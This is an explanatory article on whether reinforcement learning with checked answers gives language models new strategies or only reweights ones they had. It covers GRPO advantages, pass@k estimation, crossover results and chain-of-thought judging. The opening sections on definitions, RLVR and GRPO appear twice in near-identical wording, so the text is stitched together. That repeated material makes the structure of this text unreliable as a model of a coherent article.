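# Does reinforcement learning teach language-model agents new strategies or reweight the ones they had?

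## What the question means and how repeated sampling tests it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, first learn from a large body of text. Developers then train them with RL, which makes them better at mathematics, programming and agent tasks, in which they search, run code or operate a website over many steps.

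Researchers disagree about what RL training adds to a language model. Some expect language models to find strategies nobody has shown them, as RL systems did in Go and Atari games. Others think the model could already produce the successful behaviour, but only rarely, and that RL makes it common. Gaining something the model lacked is usually called expansion, and making existing behaviour more frequent is usually called reweighting or sharpening.

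The answer affects where money and effort should go, as Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. If RL expands what agents can do, better RL algorithms and exploration will raise the limit on their abilities. If it mostly reweights strategies they already had, the base model sets that limit, and the effort should go into pretraining and data. "Base model" here means the model that a given RL run starts from, which can be a raw pretrained model, one already tuned to follow instructions, or one distilled from a stronger model's outputs.

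### How a checked answer becomes a training signal

The question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented set of models. The model samples attempts at a task, a program checks each attempt, and an update raises the probability of the attempts that passed. For grade-school word problems, the Tulu 3 checker compares the last number in the response with the stored answer and gives a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training objective also penalizes drift from the starting model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

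Reinforcement learning updates the model using only text that the model itself has sampled, without showing it worked solutions. Most of the theoretical case for reweighting follows from this.

The case is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this dispute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with each other. For each question it samples a group of G attempts (64 in DeepSeekMath), collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each attempt an advantage:

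$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of attempt i receives the same advantage. Leaving aside the KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits the size of each step, the update moves the model's parameters along

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$ on task $x$. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

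If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. One of the algorithm's biases listed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

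The push disappears when the number of successes falls from one to zero. Every reward is then 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with all advantages at zero, the whole sum above is zero and the task contributes no reward-driven gradient. A group in which every attempt succeeds contributes none either, but in that case the model has nothing left to learn.

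How often this happens depends on the success rate p, because all G attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no successes and so give no training signal, compared with 27% of groups of 64. At a success rate of one in 100,000, even groups of 64 fail entirely 99.9% of the time. RL therefore amplifies solutions that appear in the samples but gives no direct help to those that never appear. This is the main theoretical reason to expect reweighting, and it also applies beyond GRPO. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed for a broad class of algorithms in a simplified setting. The bound rises as the base model becomes less likely to produce good responses.

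All tasks share one set of parameters, though, so I would not call the all-fail argument a proof that the boundary cannot move.

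## What the question means and how repeated sampling tests it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and raising the probability of those that score well. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned from a large body of text. These models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The extra training makes them better at mathematics and programming, and at agent tasks, in which they search, run code or operate a website over many steps.

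Researchers disagree about what RL adds. RL systems that learned Go and Atari games found strategies nobody had shown them, and one camp expects the same of language models. The other holds that the model could already produce the successful behaviour, but only rarely, and that RL makes it common. "Expansion" usually means gaining behaviour the model lacked, while "reweighting" and "sharpening" usually mean making existing behaviour more frequent.

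Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the answer affects where to spend effort. If RL expands what agents can do, better RL algorithms and exploration will raise the limit on their abilities. If it mostly reweights strategies the base model already had, the base model sets that limit, and the effort should go into pretraining and data. "Base model" here means the model that a given RL run starts from, which can be a raw pretrained model, one already tuned to follow instructions, or one distilled from a stronger model's outputs.

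### How a checked answer becomes a training signal

The question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models. The model samples attempts at a task, a program checks each attempt, and an update raises the probability of the attempts that passed. For grade-school word problems, the Tulu 3 checker extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training objective also subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

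Reinforcement learning updates the model using only text it has sampled itself, without showing it worked solutions. Most of the theoretical case for reweighting follows from this.

The case is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this dispute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with each other. For each question it samples a group of G attempts (64 in DeepSeekMath), collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an advantage for each attempt:

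$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of attempt i receives the same advantage. Leaving aside the KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits the size of each step, the update moves the model's parameters along

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$ on task $x$. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one less likely.

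If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the algorithm's biases, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

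The push vanishes when the number of successes falls from one to zero. Every reward is then 0, the mean is 0, and so is every numerator. The standard deviation is 0 as well, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the quotient comes out as 0 and not as an error. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out the consequence: with all advantages at zero the whole sum above is zero, and the task contributes no reward-driven gradient at all. (A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative, but there the model has little left to learn.)

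If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight fail entirely and provide no training signal; with groups of 64, the figure is 27%. At a success rate of one in 100,000, even groups of 64 fail entirely 99.9% of the time. RL directly reinforces only solutions that appear in the samples. This is the main theoretical reason to expect reweighting, and it applies beyond GRPO. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a class of algorithms needs a minimum number of samples, which rises as the base model assigns less probability to good responses.

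Still, the all-fail argument does not prove that RL cannot reach new tasks, because all tasks share one set of parameters. An update that rewards success on an easy task also changes the model's behaviour on hard ones. It may raise a hard task's success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 100, and that task's own groups then begin to provide a training signal. The argument shows where learning stalls if success rates don't change, but only experiments can show whether they do.

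### From one answer to a trajectory

In RLVR on mathematics, an attempt is a single response to a single prompt. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a decision problem with a horizon of one, since the episode ends once the model has responded. Agentic RL has a longer horizon. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses as its example, the model reads the shopping instruction and the current page, then writes an action such as a search or a click on "buy now". The environment returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The full record of the model's outputs and the environment's replies, from the instruction to the end of the episode, is called a trajectory or rollout.

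The replies matter because they can give the model information it had no other way to get. Zhai and colleagues use the example "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent without the answer in memory has to search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for that name. The second query depends on the result of the first, so an agent allowed only one search per attempt gains little from a thousand attempts. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure success while varying both the number of attempts (k) and the number of turns in each (T), which they call pass@(k,T).

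Long trajectories also make the training signal less precise. With an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the finished attempt succeeded, GRPO gives one advantage to the whole trajectory. A pointless click in a successful purchase is therefore reinforced as much as the search that found the product.

### Counting successes over many attempts

A rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% after reinforcement learning could mean that the model solves new tasks, or that it now reliably solves tasks it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each task many times, both before and after training. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success rate p, this probability is $1-(1-p)^k$.

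The commonly used estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which studied Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. Success rates varied widely between problems, and three examples in the paper have rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a single attempt almost always fails, but a hundred attempts include at least one success 39% of the time.

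To estimate pass@k for a task, one draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the n attempts, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Suppose four attempts yield one success, and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Plugging the observed success rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula would instead give 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44. That method underestimates pass@k on average because it is equivalent to drawing with replacement, which can count the same failure twice.

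Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts, which is a poor guide to everyday usefulness. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests, and a user normally has no such oracle. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because variety helps when only the best attempt counts. Comparing two models at the same temperature can therefore favour one of them at large k.

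Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the number of attempts, $k$. Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the tasks in a benchmark, each with probability 0.02 per attempt, and never solves the rest. After RL, the model can solve only 60% of the tasks, but each with probability 0.5 per attempt. Their pass@k scores are then $0.9\,(1-0.98^k)$ and $0.6\,(1-0.5^k)$.

| Attempts per task (k) | Base model | RL-trained model |
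|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 59.9% |
| 54 | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| 55 | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 89.5% | 60.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores more than sixteen times as high as the base model. By ten attempts its score has nearly stopped rising, while the base model's keeps climbing, and the curves cross at about k = 55. DeepSeekMath had already hinted at this pattern. RL on its instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model improved the majority vote over K answers but not pass@K. The paper interpreted this as a boost to correct responses that were already among the model's likely ones. The dispute took its present form when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported crossovers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

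Reweighting alone cannot produce a crossover, though people often take one as a sign of it. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, at least 1, and scales the incorrect ones down to match. The chance of success per attempt then cannot fall on any question, so neither can pass@k at any k. In the example, ideal reweighting would raise that chance from 0.02 to 0.5 on every task the base model could solve. One-attempt accuracy would be 45%, and the trained model would stay ahead at every k. The trained model in the table, however, can no longer solve a third of those tasks.

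A crossover is therefore evidence of loss alongside sharpening. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for this loss. As probability concentrates on the most likely next token, the expected number of distinct responses shrinks towards one, however many samples one draws. More samples don't help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. If the trained model instead stays ahead at every measured k, ideal reweighting could still explain the result.

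### What could count as new

Much of the disagreement comes from three different meanings of "new". In the strictest sense, a solution is new if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero, which puts it outside the model's support. Almost nothing is new in this sense, because a language model computes its probabilities with a function called softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. Every token therefore has some chance of coming next, and, as Wu and colleagues note, so does every finite response that the generation rules permit, including any correct proof short enough to fit. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of samples, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce the right reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular answer 100 tokens long would come up on average once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

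Some responses are impossible, but only because of the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues, for example, discard the least likely tokens at each step (top-p sampling at 0.95) and cap responses at 16,384 tokens. Changing these settings would make the excluded responses possible again. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's capability boundary by what it can solve with unlimited resampling. Taken literally, that definition would put nearly every task with a short text answer inside the boundary before any training, but in practice they measure success within 64 attempts.

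In practice, "new" means that the trained model solves a task that the base model did not solve within a feasible number of attempts. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions with at least one verified success at a stated number of samples and settings. Other papers use the term "capability boundary". Under either name, the boundary depends on k, the number of samples. A model that fails all n attempts may still have a nonzero success rate. Wu and colleagues show that, with 95% confidence, the rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 0.037% after 8,192 failures, 1.2% after 256, and 4.6% after 64, a more typical number for expensive agent tasks. A base model that fails all 64 attempts could therefore have a success rate of 4%, which is well within the range that ordinary RL can amplify.

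Chance alone can also make a task look newly solved or newly lost. Suppose training changes nothing, and the base and trained models each solve some task once in 256 attempts on average. If each model gets 256 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves the task, and the same chance that only the base model does. A handful of newly solved tasks therefore means little without a comparison to the number newly lost.

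Agents can cross the practical boundary without learning any new step. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A whole attempt succeeds about once in a thousand, and 64 attempts will most likely all fail. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, whole attempts succeed 35% of the time. At k = 64, the task goes from probably unsolved to almost certainly solved, even though the base model could already do every step. The gain is real for someone who wants the task done, but it doesn't show whether RL can produce new strategies.

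The remaining sense of "new" is invention, meaning a strategy different in kind from what the base model does. Pass@k measures this poorly because it counts solved tasks and ignores the method. A model can solve a new task with an old technique, or learn a new technique on tasks it could already solve. It can also get the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing succeeds within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues raise this problem and read some of the mathematical reasoning by hand to check whether correct answers rest on correct steps. They consider code less vulnerable to it because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

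Evidence about strategies has to come from the attempts themselves. Researchers can read them, or compute how much probability the base model assigns to the trained model's successful text. They must still judge whether combining existing steps counts as a new strategy. For example, an agent might search, read a name, and search again with that name, when the base model could already take each step separately. Researchers can agree on every success count and still disagree about whether that sequence is a new strategy.

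## Mathematics and code: the base model catches up at large k

Yue and colleagues based their case for reweighting mainly on models other groups had released. They tested each base model and its RL-trained version with the same problems, prompts and sampling settings.

For mathematics, the base models were the raw pretrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), its mathematical variant Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the RL-trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, which ran GRPO on grade-school and competition problems and rewarded only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models with strong results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each model got 1,024 attempts at every AIME problem. Models usually got 128 attempts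 per problem on larger collections, such as MATH500 (competition problems) and Minerva (science and mathematics questions, many from physics).

For programming, the base models had already been trained beyond pretraining, because RL on raw pretrained models tends to be unstable for code. One was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The main test was a set of 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. Yue and colleagues also trained and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry and other math problems that include images.

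The curves had similar shapes in all three domains. With one attempt, the RL-trained models were ahead, and the specialists led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. The base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then passed them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Some of the RL models' lead at one attempt probably comes from formatting. Yue and colleagues included no worked examples in their prompts, and without them the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text. RL can remove such failures without improving the reasoning.

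The most exact figures come from Yue and colleagues' own training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on those problems, 821 others from the same collection, and MATH500.

| Model | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Held-out problems, k = 1 | Held-out problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
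|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model's one-attempt accuracy on the held-out problems had almost tripled, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer of the 821. On the problems it had trained on, one-attempt accuracy more than quadrupled, while the number it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 58 out of 2,000.

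Between steps 150 and 450, one-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, and most of the narrowing on the held-out problems happened in the same period. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the training set, so part of the narrowing may come from training on a small set of problems for too long.

### Which problems the trained model solves, and how

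An RL-trained model could solve fewer problems than its base model overall and still solve some that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues therefore listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, the base and RL-trained programming models both solved the same 19. The base model also solved four that the RL-trained model did not, and the RL-trained model solved one that the base model did not.

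These lists are weak evidence of narrowing, since chance alone would produce a four-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. They are better evidence that RL added very little, because the RL-trained model solved none of the seven AIME problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

One apparent counterexample disappeared with more sampling. According to its developers, AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its base model, the already distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not, with 64 attempts each. On their project's website, Yue and colleagues report that the base model solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published an example of correct reasoning for each problem, which was necessary because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would almost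 certainly hit the right one in 5,120 tries. Still, at a success rate of one in 5,120, a GRPO run with groups of 64 would produce a correct solution only about once in 80 groups.

To look at the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the trained model's solutions are to the base model. Their measure was perplexity. If the base model gives a whole response $y$ of T tokens the probability $P(y \mid x)$ on problem $x$, the perplexity of that response is

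$$P(y \mid x)^{-1/T},$$

which is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability per token. Low perplexity means that the base model finds the text likely, token by token. The RL-trained model's responses scored about as low as the base model's own most typical responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model's repertoire.

They used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found the same tendency on a subset of MATH500, where a model's responses became steadily more likely under its base model as training went on. But perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance. That token raises the perplexity of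 the whole response by only about 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write the solution. Low perplexity therefore shows that most of a response is likely under the base model, but not whether the base model would have found the key idea.

### Six algorithms and a stronger teacher

To test whether GRPO caused the narrowing, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same Omni-MATH problems: GRPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate whether an attempt did better than expected. DAPO also discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, so it needs three to six times as many samples per batch.

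On the held-out problems, one-attempt accuracy ranged from 23.8% (ReMax) to 28.1% (RLOO). With 256 attempts, the range was 67.0% (DAPO) to 69.7% (Reinforce++), against 69.1% for the base model. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ matched the base model or solved a few more problems. This result is weaker than the paper's summary, in which base models overtake the trained models everywhere. GRPO's scores here are identical to those of its 150-step checkpoint, so the comparison probably shows an early stage of training, before most of the narrowing.

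Yue and colleagues also measure what they call the sampling efficiency gap, the difference between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's accuracy with one attempt. If RL only made the base model's rare successes reliable, and did so perfectly, the gap would be zero. On the held-out problems, it stayed above 40 points for all six algorithms. Reweighting alone could therefore still produce very large gains, so a model can improve greatly under RL without going beyond what its base model could do.

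Raising the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k a little, though the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left one-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Loss of variety is another possible explanation. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links the limited pass@k of RL-trained models to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

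Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, and the distilled model stayed well ahead at every k. Imitation avoids the main limit of RL described earlier because the model can learn from solutions it would never have sampled itself.

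The comparison between the distilled and RL-trained models is less controlled than the comparison of algorithms, because different teams trained them with different methods and different amounts of data and compute. It still shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can have a wider boundary, so model size cannot be what limited the RL-trained model.

### How learning one problem can undo another

Rewarding success on some problems should not, on the face of it, make others unsolvable. Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss to the parameters that all problems share. When training updates the model on attempt $y$ at problem $x$, the log-probability of a different response $y'$ to a different problem $x'$ changes by approximately

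$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \, A(x,y) \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x'),$$

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. The dot product measures whether the two responses pull the parameters in the same direction. If it is negative, rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ less likely. If it is positive and $y$ was a failure, punishing $y$ drags $y'$ down too, even when $y'$ is a correct solution. Nguyen and colleagues call such losses negative interference.

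The losses are uneven across problems because the model learns from its own samples, so a correct solution that rarely appears is rarely reinforced. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, but this only partly compensates. In a large group, the average push towards success per attempt is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a question with success rate $p$, which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%. Questions the model already answers fairly often therefore dominate the updates. Those updates have harmful side effects on the other questions, which get little reinforcement of their own. Nguyen and colleagues describe the outcome as winner-take-all.

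They tested this account on Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had the base model write four responses to each training problem, then tracked the probability of those responses during training. The correct ones became less likely, and the drop per update grew. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference also tended to have a larger fall in pass@128.

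One example is Qwen2.5-Math, whose base model solves some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, and RL gradually eliminated the use of code. On Minerva, where code had been more accurate, the model lost coverage.

The probability measurements support the theory less than they seem to. If training makes a model settle on one good solution to a problem, the base model's other correct solutions become less likely, even though the trained model solves the problem more often. A change of style would also make them less likely. Because interference and pass@k both drift during training, a correlation between them doesn't show that one causes the other.

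An intervention gives better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues changed the training in two ways and called the result SELF. It learns only from problems on which the model's single most likely response fails, which keeps the easy problems from dominating. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with one that is large whenever the model stops producing responses its base model used to give. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores at large k were:

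| Benchmark | Attempts (k) | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 81.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| MATH500 | 256 | 96.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Minerva | 256 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO ended below the base model at large k in ten of twelve comparisons, while SELF ended above the base model in nine. SELF's one-attempt accuracy stayed close to GRPO's. The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the choice of problems and how much from the new penalty, and a three-point difference on AIME is a single problem. Still, the results suggest that learning from a checked answer does not necessarily cause the narrowing.

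### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In all the results so far, an attempt succeeds if its final answer is right. This is a weak test on AIME at large k. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 67.6% of AIME 2025 with 1,024 attempts, only slightly more than the 64% expected from blind guessing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 48.2% before GRPO and 25.3% after it. Such a drop could occur without any change in reasoning if the model spread its wrong answers over more numbers before GRPO than after it.

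Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, centre their reply on the fact that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is wrong. In one of their examples, a geometry problem about a tetrahedron, the base model Qwen2.5-32B starts from a wrong volume formula, sets up a determinant with wrong entries, never evaluates it, and then gives the correct answer, 104. Pass@k counts this as a success whether the model guessed the answer or remembered it.

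Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up and in places moved ahead, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. RL made less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model reasoned its way to most answers within a few attempts. It made no difference on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attributed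 to the training data containing only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also offer a theorem on why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of attempts that reason correctly. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

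$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed reasoning}.$$

As long as α exceeds β, training favours correct reasoning on average. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and $p_c$ = 0.2, responses with correct reasoning average +1.46 and those with flawed reasoning average −0.36. But every response with a correct final answer gets +1.69, even if its reasoning is flawed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β, in which case RL reinforces bad reasoning. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still rested on flawed steps.

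The theorem is also compatible with pure reweighting, because it concerns correct reasoning that already appears in the samples. If $p_c$ is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Only the AIME curves provide evidence about expansion, because the trained model reasons correctly on problems where the base model never did in 1,024 attempts.

Those curves depend on a language model's verdicts, because there were too many solutions to check by hand. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the judge and confirmed its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. It judged each solution three times, and they plotted the results under three rules, which required one approval, a majority, or all three. The RL-trained model still scored highly under the strictest rule.

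Repeated judging helps against random slips. If a judge wrongly approves a flawed solution 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will approve the same one three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But a model that misses a subtle error once may well miss it every time. Wrong approvals would mostly benefit whichever model produces more lucky answers, presumably the base model, making the gap look smaller than it is. Wrong rejections could make it look larger. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so a base model that writes a short, valid solution may fail where a more explicit solution passes. It's hard to know how much of the gap is real without a count of the judge's errors for each model. The main comparison also rests on a single pair of models.

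The objection only slightly weakens Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model could already solve the problems. They had read solutions by hand, focusing on problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one correct chain of reasoning, and the RL-trained model solved 25, 23 of them with correct reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 changed little. Among the hardest of those 18, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the RL-trained model on four of six.

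These readings show that the base model can reason its way through hard problems, but they are too few to show that it can do so on more problems than the trained model. On AIME, lucky answers cast the most doubt on the part of the claim that says training narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

Base models also overtook RL-trained models at large k in code. These results are stronger evidence of narrowing than the mathematics results, because programs rarely pass by luck. But the evidence from code is mixed. Wen and colleagues note that the AceReason-Nemotron developers reported a lasting advantage for their RL-trained model on a later edition of LiveCodeBench, and took this as a sign that base models had been guessing in mathematics. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base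 LLMs* claims that RL can extend the reasoning boundary, which is a stronger claim than the first version made. In the introduction, Wen and colleagues now write that "some" RL-trained models fail to improve pass@k.

### Short runs and unfamiliar tests

Other critics argue that the RL runs were too short and too narrow in subject for exploration to begin. Yue and colleagues' mathematics run lasted 450 steps, and one of the released programming models was trained for 832. Pass@256 on the Omni-MATH problems fell at every checkpoint of the 450-step run, which counts against this argument. But that run repeated a small set of problems many times, so it is a poor test of what a long run on varied problems would do, and a later experiment with more than two thousand steps had a different result.

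Yue and colleagues say on their project website that they have not shown that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and that larger models and more data might change the result. In a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, they added a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral trained from its Mistral Medium 3 using RL alone and which was close to the frontier in mid-2025. They reported the same pattern. They also stated the general finding more cautiously than in the paper, saying that RL "rarely" expands the boundary and that very few problems are solvable only after RL.

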